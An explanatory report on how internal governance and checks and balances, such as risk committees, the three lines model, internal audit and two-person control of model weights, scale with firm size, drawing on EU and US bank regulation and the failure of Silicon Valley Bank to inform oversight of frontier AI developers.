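# Scaling internal governance and checks and balances to the size and risk of frontier AI developers

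## What internal checks are and how rules scale them

Internal governance is the set of bodies, roles and procedures a company uses to decide on, limit and check its own risks. Even the smallest company has some, though it may only be an owner who reads the bank statements. The law requires far more of banks and publicly traded companies because outsiders bear much of the loss when they fail. But it rarely requires as much of a village savings bank as of an international bank. This difference reflects the principle of proportionality, which holds that how demanding a requirement is should match a firm's size, complexity and risk. In banking, size is a reasonable proxy for complexity and risk because a bank with more assets can usually lose more of other people's money.

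In the past few years, researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have begun to apply these checks to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Size is a poorer guide to risk for these developers, because a company with few staff may have a model capable of serious harm. Outsiders also have nothing like a bank's ledger to help them test the company's claim that its model is safe.

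### The checks themselves

A board of directors oversees a company's executives on behalf of its owners. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) notes in *The Three Lines Model* (2020) that directors commonly have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. They therefore depend heavily on what the executives tell them. A board risk committee is a smaller group of directors who oversee risk and have the time to press for detail. A bank's risk committee might ask how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points, and whether the directors had ever agreed to a loss of that size.

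In an AI developer, the comparable decision is whether to release a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to senior managers, who follow a written go/no-go protocol and may have their own risk committee. The board's committee oversees how the managers approved the release but does not approve it itself. The two committees can easily share a name, but if a company has only the management committee, its managers are overseeing their own decisions.

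Independent review means assessment by people who did not build the thing being assessed and do not answer to those who did. They may work inside or outside the company. In a bank, for example, analysts from outside the lending business test a credit-scoring model before loan officers rely on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) as its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The power to approve reviewers matters because a company that picks its own can pick lenient ones.

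Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can both carry out and approve a risky action. *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), staff guidance from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, lists the jobs to keep apart in company accounting: authorising a transaction, recording it, reconciling the records and holding the asset. At a bank, for example, the officer who grants a loan does not also pay out the money. At an AI developer, the asset that most needs this protection is the model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic compared its approach to a vault that opens only when two people bring two keys. No employee has standing access to the critical systems.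 An engineer who needs to copy weights asks a colleague for access, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its security controls, though this is self-reported.

Internal audit is a team inside the company that reports to the board and tests whether controls work. A bank's internal auditors might pull a sample of large loans and look for the second signature. At an AI developer, they could pull the record of a release and check that the evaluations took place before the approval. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues for such a team but concedes that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise a practice that does not work. *How frontier AI companies could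 implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to design one.

### The three lines model

In the three lines model, some people take risks, others monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The model's origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. Financial regulators began to recommend it after the crisis of 2007–2008, and Schuett adapted it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023).

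In his version, the first line is the people who do the research and build the products. Responsibility starts with the research leads at a medium-sized laboratory, or with the managers of individual AI products at a big technology company, and rises through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. These people identify the risks of their own work, estimate them using model evaluations and put safeguards in place. They keep the board informed of the results and of the overall level of risk.

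The second line, like the first, is part of management. It consists of the risk management team and, as long as they advise and do not decide, the lawyers and compliance staff. They supply expertise that the first line lacks, such as how to test for dangerous capabilities, and challenge the first line's work. A chief risk officer leads them and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that bad news can reach the directors without going through the chief executive.

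Internal audit is the third line. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board's audit committee. The auditors interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, look for flaws in the safety framework and judge whether the first two lines do their work. Schuett wants outside auditors to complement the internal team, not replace it, because they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and they see only a snapshot. When he wrote, most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected the societal risks of AI, and medium-sized laboratories usually had none.

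Schuett expects this arrangement to close gaps in risk coverage, which can arise when no one owns a diffuse risk, when two teams each assume the other is handling it, or when the person in charge lacks the time or knowledge to do so. He also expects it to catch practices that look sound on paper but fail in use. For example, a company that relies on a single list of risks may miss whatever the list omits. He counts the search for such failures among the best arguments for the arrangement. Internal audit can also give part-time directors something they need, a source of information inside the company that is independent of the executives. He admits that the argument is mostly theoretical and that no public data show how many AI incidents came from gaps in coverage.

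One objection is that three lines blur responsibility. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model's use in finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A manager may approve a release assuming that the risk team would have objected to anything serious, while the risk team stays quiet assuming that audit will catch it. Schuett replies briefly that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but do not put the whole model in question, and that practitioners have improved it over the years. That alone would not persuade a sceptic, but the way he assigns roles is a better answer. He advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk between two executives, makes the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk process, and would rather widen an existing risk team than create a separate one for AI. Campos and colleagues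 similarly use a "risk owner", a named senior manager who answers for a particular risk, and they bar the chief risk officer from that role. If a company keeps to such assignments, the manager who approved the release stays answerable even if the other lines missed the problem.

Critics also say that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and may lack the skill to challenge it. There is also little evidence that the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was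 small and the survey measured perception. The IIA, an advocate for its own profession, cites a 2020 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which internal audit detected 15% of reported fraud and corruption cases, compared with 4% for external audit and 40% for tips. These figures apply only loosely to dangerous capabilities in AI models, which don't leave traces in the books as fraud tends to.

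### Why small firms find separation difficult

These checks require enough people to fill the roles. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a US body that publishes a framework for internal control, describes firms that lack them. A few employees each do several jobs, including jobs that should be kept separate. Qualified independent directors are hard to attract, partly because the firm can pay them little and partly because candidates doubt that the chief executive will share power. Often a founder dominates. This has advantages, since a founder who knows every side of the business can tell when a report looks wrong. But the founder can also usually override any control.

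A firm in this position can use compensating controls, which are substitute checks such as later review by an owner or director. The PCAOB gives the example of an office furnishings company where one employee has access to both a locked storeroom and the stock records, and so could take components and hide the loss. The company cannot spare a second person, so the purchasing manager spot-checks the components and compares them with the general ledger. The storeroom employee cannot enter or change anything in the ledger, and so cannot alter it to hide missing components.

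According to the IIA, a firm may combine the first and second lines, since both are part of management. Internal audit cannot be combined with them, because nobody can give an independent opinion on work they are responsible for. A small firm can hire an outside provider to do the audit, but the firm remains responsible for making sure it is effective.

### An example with six people

Suppose a company of six people trains a highly capable model on rented computers. The founder runs the company, three researchers train the model, and an engineer maintains the systems and controls access to them. The sixth person tests the model for dangerous capabilities and handles contracts and payroll. Somebody has to build the model, evaluate it, approve its release and audit the whole process.

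A company of six people cannot make these four jobs independent of one another, even if it gives each job to a different person. The evaluator needs the researchers' help to draw out everything the model can do. The founder who approves the release also chose what to build and needs the income from it. Any auditor from among the six would be checking either their own work or that of the person who sets their pay. The company has only one chain of command, and rearranging the staff cannot create a second.

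It can still do a good deal. A two-person rule for copying weights needs only two people, and Anthropic claimed in 2023 that even young laboratories without large resources could implement such controls. The weak point is the engineer, who could switch the rule off, so consent to changes in the access system should come from someone else, preferably an outside director. The substitute checks that COSO lists for accounts also have fairly close equivalents:

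| COSO's check for company accounts | Equivalent in the six-person developer |
|---|---|
| Read reports of detailed transactions | An outside director reads the log of every access to the weights |
| Inspect documents for selected transactions | A hired expert reruns a few evaluations, chosen without notice |
| Count physical assets and compare with the records | Two employees together count the copies of the weights and compare with the register |
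| Check reconciliations | The director compares the cloud provider's bill with the list of training runs |

The check in the last row has the same advantage as the storeroom check, because the provider writes the bill and an unrecorded training run would show up as an unexplained charge. The company can also hire an outside auditor who reports to the director, not the founder, and give staff a direct line to that director. The share of frauds discovered through tips suggests that this line is worth having, though staff who use it won't stay anonymous for long in a group of six.

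The founder can overrule everyone inside the company, so approval of a release is an independent check only if an outside director has the power to block it. Most compensating controls also operate after the event. A bookkeeper who finds February's error in March can correct it, but nobody can recall weights that someone has copied and taken away. Schuett likewise observes that frontier models can proliferate rapidly and that preventing harm from a deployed model is difficult. The company can therefore leave reversible steps to later review, but it needs a second person's consent before anyone copies weights or releases a model. For a release, that person must be someone the founder cannot overrule.

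### Three ways to scale a rule

Lawmakers can scale a rule to a company in three ways. The simplest is a threshold, a fixed level of something such as assets, revenue or training compute, above which a requirement applies. Firms can tell whether the rule covers them, and a supervisor can easily check the number. United States banking rules rely heavily on asset thresholds. But the number may not track the danger. A threshold of fifty employees would free the six-person company from every duty, whatever its model could do, and would burden a company of sixty whose models are harmless. A training compute threshold tracks danger more closely, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Any threshold also gives firms just below it a reason to stay there.

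A general standard applied proportionately covers every firm but requires different things of each. European banking rules work this way, as does the auditing standard that the PCAOB guidance explains. Every audit of internal control must comply with that standard, whatever the company's size, but the auditor adapts the work to features such as the number of business lines and layers of management. Under such a rule, the six-person company would have to show that its substitute checks achieve what separation would have achieved. Compliance then depends on judgement. The firm has a motive to judge itself simple, the supervisor may know too little to disagree, and two supervisors may treat similar firms differently. An auditor who fears blame may also demand as much of a small firm as of a large one.

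The third way is to give a supervisor the power to designate a particular firm and impose duties on it that its size would not trigger. Lawmakers can add this power to a threshold to cover risky firms below it, such as a small company with a dangerous model. However, firms cannot tell in advance whether the duties will fall on them, and the supervisor is exposed to some lobbying and political pressure. Designation may also come too late, because the supervisor has to know that the model exists and roughly what it can do, and a company below every reporting threshold has no duty to tell anyone.

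## European banks: one standard applied in proportion

Every bank in the European Union must meet the same general standard of internal governance, but a simple bank may meet it with fewer people and committees than a complex one. The standard comes from the Capital Requirements Directive, a 2013 law that the EU amended in 2019 and 2024. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works to align bank supervision across the member states, gives the details in its guidelines on internal governance. The current guidelines replaced a 2017 set when they took effect on 31 December 2021, and a newer revision is about to replace them.

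### What every bank must have

Under the directive, every bank must have a clear organisational structure with defined lines of responsibility. It must also have processes to identify, manage, monitor and report its risks, adequate internal controls, well-managed computer systems, and pay policies that do not encourage excessive risk. The board is responsible for all of this and must ensure that the bank separates duties and prevents conflicts of interest. Because some countries give banks one board and others two, the guidelines assign duties by function. Executive members run the bank, and non-executive members oversee and challenge them.

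In its *Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025), the EBA explains these rules by pointing to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It acknowledges that weak governance did not directly trigger the crisis, but considers the two closely associated. Some boards may not have understood the risks their banks were taking, and risk managers often lacked staff, standing or expertise. The EBA also says that sound governance helped some banks get through the crisis significantly better than others, but it gives no figures. Those banks may also have held safer loans to begin with.

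The guidelines have less legal force than the directive. Banks and national supervisors must "make every effort to comply", and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must give the EBA its reasons. A bank therefore deals with the guidelines mainly through its supervisor, which is the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest banks in the euro area and a national authority for most small banks.

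### Who decides what is proportionate

The August 2025 draft lists fourteen things that determine how elaborate a bank's arrangements should be:

- its balance-sheet total, including subsidiaries
- the countries where it operates and the size of its business in each
- its legal form and whether it belongs to a group
- whether it is listed on a stock exchange
- whether it has permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own internal models
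- the services it has a licence for and performs
- its business model, its strategy, and the complexity of its activities and organisation
- its risk strategy, its risk appetite and its actual risk profile, including the supervisor's findings on its capital and liquidity
- its ownership and funding
- its types of client and the complexity of its products
- its use of outside providers and its sales channels
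- its information technology, including backup systems and outside suppliers
- whether it meets the legal definition of a small and non-complex institution, or of a large one
- for a branch of a non-EU bank, the class in which the law places it

A bank applies these criteria when it designs its own arrangements, and its supervisor applies them again when it reviews the bank. The EBA does not assign weights to the criteria, so a bank and its supervisor can interpret the same list differently. For example, a bank with €3 billion in assets might have a simple business lending to local homebuyers but face technology risk because it depends on one outside company for all its computer systems. A sensible supervisor might accept a small risk department but still insist on close oversight of the supplier.

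Size comes first on the list, but the EBA cautions that size or systemic importance "may not, by itself, be indicative" of a bank's exposure to risk. Banks have an incentive to overlook this. A supervisor can correct them because it already holds much of the evidence, such as the balance sheet, the licence and the group structure, and independently assesses the bank's capital and liquidity.

### Which banks need a board risk committee

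The directive requires a separate board risk committee only at "significant" institutions. These include banks whose failure could damage the global financial system and banks of similar importance to the EU or a member state. National authorities identify the second group by size, importance to the economy, cross-border business and ties to other financial firms. The supervisor or national law can add other banks based on their size, organisation and the nature, scope and complexity of their activities. The general standard therefore relies partly on designation, and no single asset figure determines which banks across the EU need a committee.

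Only non-executive directors may sit on the risk committee. It advises the board on how much risk the bank should accept and helps the board oversee how managers keep to that level, but the board keeps overall responsibility. At systemically important banks, the 2021 guidelines also call for an independent chair and a majority of independent members.

A bank that is not significant does not need a risk committee, but its non-executive directors must then do the committee's work. At a significant bank, a few directors study a risk such as rising interest rates and report back to the others, whereas at a smaller bank all the non-executive directors consider it along with the board's other business. The duty is the same, but the smaller bank's board may bring less time and expertise to it, which is acceptable only if the risks are simple enough for part-time directors to understand.

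A bank that is not significant may also combine its risk and audit committees if the supervisor allows it. Members of the combined committee need the knowledge for both jobs. Significant banks must keep the committees separate. The risk committee considers the risks the bank plans to take, while the audit committee reviews the accounts and whether controls worked. A director on both may have to judge the results of a limit he or she recommended a year earlier.

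### What a small bank may merge, and what it may not

Below the board, banks have three control functions: risk management, compliance and internal audit. Risk management and compliance both belong to the second line of the three lines model, and the guidelines let a small bank combine them. If a bank is too small or simple to justify a separate appointment, the directive also lets a senior employee with other duties take charge of them, provided those duties create no conflict of interest, as being head of lending would.

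Under the EBA guidelines, every control function must be independent of the business it controls, and its head must be able to warn the non-executive directors directly. An executive board member may be responsible for a control function only if their other duties do not compromise it. These rules are stricter than the IIA's advice, which accepts that a firm may combine its first and second lines.

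Internal audit must stay separate from every other function, whatever the size of the bank. A small bank can hire an outside firm, or another company in its group, to do the audit work, as the IIA also allows. At least two people must direct the business, and the chair of the board's supervisory side cannot also be chief executive. The EBA adds that no single member or small group should dominate the board's decisions.

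The smallest workable arrangement might therefore have two executives. One runs lending and the other runs risk management and compliance, while an outside auditor examines the work of both and reports to non-executive directors. A company with one founder in charge of everything, like the six-person AI developer described earlier, could not get a banking licence.

These minimum requirements apply to each bank, but supervisors can waive some of them for a bank permanently affiliated to a central body, as many cooperative banks are. Branches of non-EU banks have separate rules because a branch has no board. A branch must still have at least two suitable people in charge, and its control functions must be independent of its operations.

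### The small and non-complex institution

The thirteenth criterion refers to the definition of a small and non-complex institution in the Capital Requirements Regulation, the law that accompanies the directive. To qualify, a bank must have averaged no more than €5 billion in total assets over the four years before the current reporting year. A member state may set a lower limit.

To qualify, a bank must meet other conditions besides the one on asset size. It must do little trading on its own account. Derivatives held for trading may not exceed 2% of its total on- and off-balance-sheet assets, and all its derivatives together may not exceed 5%. More than 75% of both its assets and its liabilities must involve customers and other counterparties in the European Economic Area. Any duties it has to plan for its own failure must be simplified ones. It also must not use internal models to set its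 capital requirements, with a limited exception for subsidiaries.

A bank that meets these conditions can still refuse the status, and its supervisor can deny it after looking at the bank's size, complexity, risk profile and ties to other firms. The definition combines a size limit with a test of what the bank does, and lets the supervisor overrule both. A €4 billion bank with large derivatives holdings is under the size limit but does not qualify. The four-year average makes the limit harder to game, because a bank cannot regain the status just by moving assets off its books for a few weeks at the end of the year.

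For internal governance, a bank's status as small and non-complex is only one of the fourteen criteria. A bank that grows from €4.9 billion to €5.5 billion in assets does not need a board risk committee as a result, because that requirement depends on whether the bank is significant. Proportionality depends on judgement especially for the many banks that are too large to be small and non-complex but not important enough to be significant.

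Small and non-complex status has a more direct effect in some areas. Legal 500's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026) describes a consultation that the Central Bank of Ireland opened in November 2026 on how it uses its discretion over smaller banks. The central bank considers that small and non-complex banks may plan for environmental and social risks in less detail, with fewer updates and simpler scenarios and measures. The consultation also covers its choices on corporate governance and how they fit with Irish governance requirements dating from 2015. A small bank in Dublin may therefore face somewhat different requirements from a similar bank in Vienna, even though both are subject to the same directive.

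### Two banks compared

One hypothetical bank is listed, has €600 billion in assets, and lends, trades and takes deposits in fifteen countries. It uses internal models, and the authorities have designated it as systemically important. Another is a savings bank with €1.5 billion in assets that takes deposits and makes loans in one region. It is small and non-complex, and neither its supervisor nor national law treats it as significant.

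| Control | Large cross-border bank | Small savings bank |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | At least two people direct the business, and the chair is not the chief executive | The same |
| Board risk committee | Required, with a majority of independent members | Optional; without one, the non-executive directors do its work |
| Risk and audit committees | Must stay separate | May combine if the supervisor agrees |
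| Board nomination committee | Required, unless national law gives the board no part in choosing its members | Optional |
| Risk management | A department under its own senior head | May have a head with other tasks that do not conflict |
| Compliance | A department of its own | May merge with risk management |
| Internal audit | Separate from all other functions | Also separate, though an outside provider may do the work |
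| Access to non-executive directors | Heads of control functions can warn them directly | The same |

The savings bank needs fewer committees, departments and specialist staff, but its auditor must still be independent and have direct access to the directors.

Now suppose the savings bank starts to attract deposits from across Europe through a website and lends most of the money to a single property group. Its total assets stay at €1.5 billion, so it crosses no asset threshold. But its funding, clients and risk profile have all changed, and under the guidelines its controls should change with them. The supervisor can require more and can withdraw the bank's small and non-complex status.

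Here, the flexible standard covers a change that a fixed asset limit would miss. But the savings bank is the first to judge whether it is still simple. If it continues to say it is, the supervisor may not learn of the change until its next review, after the bank has made the loans.

### The revision of 2025 and 2026

The EBA (2025) consulted on its draft revision from 7 August to 7 November 2025. The main reason for the revision was the 2024 amendment of the directive, known as CRD VI, which requires banks to write down who is responsible for what. Each executive board member, senior manager and key function holder must have an individual statement of roles and duties. Key function holders are people with significant influence over the bank who do not sit on its board, such as the chief financial officer or the head of internal audit. The bank must also produce a mapping of duties, which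 the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *Financial Regulation*, describes as a comprehensive document that the bank must keep up to date alongside the statements.

The mapping should reveal any risk that nobody is responsible for. For example, if no statement covers the bank's cloud provider, comparing the statements should reveal the omission. Schuett expects the three lines model to close the same kind of gap in AI companies.

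The EBA's *Consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (2025) lists the German Banking Industry Committee, the European Savings and Retail Banking Group and the European Banking Federation among the respondents. One submission, *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, argued that the draft went further than legislators had intended and would in practice turn guidelines into binding obligations. It asked for a text that set out principles, stayed proportionate and allowed for different kinds of board. The objection is serious for small banks, because a long list of required entries takes much the same effort to work through however few managers a bank has.

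The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2025) also objected that the draft deleted an instruction that had little to do with size. In the 2021 guidelines, the EBA had told supervisors to take national law into account and to specify, where necessary, which body in a bank should perform which task. The EBF argued that the deletion made no sense because CRD VI is a directive, which each country must write into its own law, and because national differences in bank governance are deliberate. In its background notes to the draft, the EBA still said that supervisors "may clarify" which bodies the tasks belong to. This partly answers the complaint, though a permission in the notes is weaker than an instruction in the guidelines.

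The EBA has since issued the final guidelines, according to *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman dated 25 November 2026. They will apply two months after they are published in all EU languages. The EBA kept the statements and the mapping because the directive requires them. It expects the cost to be limited, since banks already hold the necessary information. That is plausible for a bank that keeps good job descriptions, but less so for a small bank where people have divided the work by habit. Such a bank probably has the most to gain from writing down who does what.

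The EBA agreed to require less detail in the mapping. A&O Shearman explains that the final text replaces the draft's detailed minimum list of contents with a shorter, more flexible description that includes a summary of duties, reporting lines and how the bank reaches decisions. The mapping should suit the bank's size, nature, organisation and complexity, and allow it to find gaps between its activities and the roles of its staff. The board must approve it, but minor updates do not need a full new approval. A person with several roles in one bank needs only one statement, which helps small banks, where such people are common. The EBA also removed the suggestion that statements might indicate how much time each role should take.

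Under the final text, an individual statement does not release an executive from the board's collective responsibility. A named manager is responsible for the task, and the other executives share that responsibility.

In other concessions, the EBA shortened the period that a former chief executive must wait before chairing the same bank, dropped a prescriptive list of indicators for monitoring diversity and tied the demands on branches of non-EU banks more closely to the risk they pose. The ECB is moving in the same direction for the largest banks. According to the German news agency report *EZB vereinfacht Regeln für Großbanken im Euroraum* (dpa-AFX), the ECB has weakened a draft guide on governance and risk culture and will instead publish a report on good practice in the first quarter of 2027. German banking associations want further relief so that European banks can compete with rivals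 in the United States and Britain, where regulators have loosened rules adopted after the financial crisis. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, denies that simplification means lower standards.

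## United States banks: asset thresholds and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators in the United States rely more on fixed numbers than European regulators do. A bank's total assets determine whether it must have a board risk committee, whether it must write a detailed framework for governing its risks, and how strictly the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regulates its parent company. Banks of every size must operate safely, but many of the detailed duties apply only once a bank reaches a threshold. A bank can therefore identify most of its duties from its balance sheet, without weighing fourteen criteria as a European bank must.

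The duties also depend on who supervises the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks, which have a federal charter. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, as well as some banks with state charters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises many of the other state-chartered banks.

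### The OCC's heightened standards

The OCC began its stricter approach to large banks in 2010 with a programme of "heightened expectations", a response to the financial crisis (OCC, 2025). It turned the programme into formal guidelines in 2014. These apply to any national bank whose assets average at least $50 billion over four quarters, and to smaller banks whose parent company controls a bank of that size. Unlike the EBA's guidelines, they are directly enforceable.

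The standards centre on a written risk governance framework, which records who may take which risks, up to what limits, and who checks. Under the text published by the OCC (2023), a bank's independent risk managers design the framework and review it at least once a year, and the board or its risk committee approves it. The framework must cover credit, interest-rate, liquidity and operational risk, among others. It is based on a statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take, with numerical limits for earnings, capital and liquidity, such as a cap on the share of its capital that the bank could lose if interest rates rose. The limits have to be tight enough that managers and directors reduce risk before the bank is in danger.

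The OCC assigns duties according to the three lines model. Front-line units include lenders, traders, and the operations and technology staff who support them. Each unit is responsible for the risks of its own work, sets written limits, and reports at least quarterly on whether it has kept to them.

Independent risk managers set limits on concentrations across the whole bank, such as total lending to one industry. They must tell the board when their assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, and when the chief executive is failing to follow the framework. To reduce the career risk of reporting these problems, the OCC requires the board or its risk committee to approve the hiring, dismissal and pay of the head of risk. No front-line executive may oversee the risk managers.

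Internal auditors check both the front line and the risk managers. When the auditors find a material problem, they report its root cause to the board's audit committee, along with a judgement on whether the two groups spotted and fixed it in time. The internal auditors, an outside party or both together must also assess the whole framework independently each year.

The board must hold managers to the framework and, when necessary, oppose proposals that would take the bank past its limits. At least two directors must be independent, which excludes anyone who has worked for the bank or its parent in the previous three years. This requirement is modest compared with the independent majority that the EBA wants on the risk committees of systemically important banks. The directors also approve a strategic plan covering at least three years, receive ongoing training and assess their own performance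 annually.

A bank that grows past $50 billion in assets has eighteen months to comply. The delay gives it time to hire risk managers and write a framework, and the four-quarter average keeps one unusual quarter from bringing it under the rules. Eighteen months is reasonable for a firm that changes slowly, but a frontier developer might train several generations of models in that time.

### The Dodd-Frank rule and the 2018 law

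The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, contains a separate rule for bank holding companies. According to Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, companies with more than $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* adds that the officer had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, set policies for risk oversight and monitor whether managers kept to their limits.

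In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) note that it raised the asset threshold for requiring a risk committee to $50 billion. A company with $20 billion in assets could therefore keep its committee or abolish it. The law also raised the $50 billion threshold for the Federal Reserve's enhanced prudential standards, which are stricter rules on matters such as capital, liquidity and risk management. These standards now generally start at $100 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*.

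Regulators have also lowered thresholds. From 2019 the OCC required recovery plans, which set out how a bank would restore its finances after a severe shock, only from banks with at least $250 billion in assets. It lowered the threshold to $100 billion in late 2024, then abolished the requirement in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, 2026). A bank with $150 billion therefore became subject to the requirement and was released from it within about eighteen months, whether or not its risk had changed.

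| Requirement | Threshold before the change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | $10 billion | $50 billion under the 2018 law |
| Federal Reserve's enhanced standards | $50 billion | Generally $100 billion after the 2018 law |
| OCC's heightened standards | $50 billion | $700 billion proposed in December 2025 |
| OCC's recovery planning | $250 billion | $100 billion in late 2024, then abolished in March 2026 |

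### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. During the technology boom of 2020 and 2021, its customers deposited large sums, and its holding company's assets roughly tripled, from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, while many start-ups found it harder to raise money and drew down their deposits. In March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank within two days of the announcement.

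With $71 billion in assets, the holding company was large enough to need a board risk committee even under the 2018 law, and it had one. Before 2018, a company of that size would also have been subject to the Federal Reserve's enhanced standards. Under the new thresholds, most of those standards did not apply until its average assets passed $100 billion, after much of its growth. The OCC's heightened standards never applied because the bank had a state charter.

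For about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising fast, SVB had no permanent chief risk officer. The board committee that oversaw risk therefore worked without the executive responsible for telling it about problems. Supervisors had identified much of what was wrong, but this did not prevent the bank's failure. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. These were problems that supervisors had told it to fix and did not yet consider fixed.

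Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure and published it that April. In his covering letter, he first blamed the bank's managers, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Federal Reserve, 2023). Senior managers had failed to control basic interest-rate and liquidity risk, and directors had failed to hold them to account. Barr also blamed Federal Reserve supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement (2023), supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did too little about the weaknesses they did find.

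Barr also concluded that the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own decision to tailor its standards to different groups of banks had left SVB with lower capital and liquidity requirements and lighter supervision. However, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage from the review quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

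Barr also argued that a change in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective. That claim is harder to assess than one about a capital requirement, because no one can measure how assertive examiners would otherwise have been. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a bankregblog post, described the review's conclusions on this subject as both its most interesting and its "most nebulous".

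Critics disputed Barr's third cause, the 2018 law. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, accepts that managers and supervisors failed but blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases rather than the law. The rate increases reduced the value of SVB's bonds, but they also reduced the value of other banks' bonds, and most of those banks survived. Barr called SVB an outlier because of its concentrated business, its exposure to interest rates and its reliance on uninsured deposits. This weakens the case for blaming inflation and, equally, the case for blaming the 2018 law, which also applied to banks of similar size that did not fail.

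The bank's own choices explain its failure more than supervision or regulation does. Supervisors could have limited the damage by acting sooner, and stricter rules might have made them do so or left the bank with more cash. But no asset threshold would have identified what made SVB unusual. A bank of the same size with insured household deposits and short-term loans would have had the same duties but a much smaller risk of a run.

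### The proposal to raise the threshold to $700 billion

In December 2025, the OCC proposed to apply its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets. It expects this to reduce the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, gives a fall from 31 to five because it counts whole banking organisations, some of which own more than one covered bank. The OCC also gives that count in a footnote.

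The OCC considers the standards so prescriptive that they may be justified only at the largest and most complex banks. For example, a board or one of its committees must now approve a talent management programme, which takes time away from overseeing strategy and major risks. Banks below the new threshold would still need sound risk management but could design it to fit their business. OCC examiners would stop comparing these banks' internal procedures with a detailed standard and concentrate on risks to the banks' finances.

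In support, the OCC quotes Jeremy Newell's testimony at a 2023 congressional hearing on bank failures and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, SVB's supervisor. Newell argued that supervisors had come to examine banks' processes instead of the financial condition those processes are meant to protect. The criticism is reasonable in SVB's case, because the bank's bonds and uninsured deposits were visible in its accounts. An examiner with limited time would have done better to study those than to check the wording of a policy. But an effective limit on interest-rate risk, which is also a process, could have stopped the managers from buying so many long-term bonds.

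The estimated savings don't make a strong case for the change. The OCC estimates that complying takes each organisation 3,776 hours a year, worth about $495,000. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about 0.001% of its assets. Larger savings depend on banks cutting staff. The OCC's most plausible estimate of the combined savings for all the excluded organisations is about $67 million, which assumes that most of them cut staff by 10%. Its upper estimate is $233 million.

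The OCC says the jobs that banks might cut are duplicates across the lines of defence. Some may be, but the three lines model duplicates some work on purpose so that the second line can challenge the first. The OCC concedes that excluded banks might spend too little on risk management, but considers this risk low because its general safety standards and oversight would not change. However, its examiners would spend less time on those banks' risk management.

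The $700 billion threshold has little to do with internal governance. The OCC first considered $500 billion, then chose $700 billion to match a recent rule on the capital of the largest banking groups, which makes the rulebook simpler. But it offers no evidence that a bank's need for independent risk managers changes at that size. It also asks for comments on other figures, on adjusting the threshold for inflation or economic growth, and on abolishing the standards.

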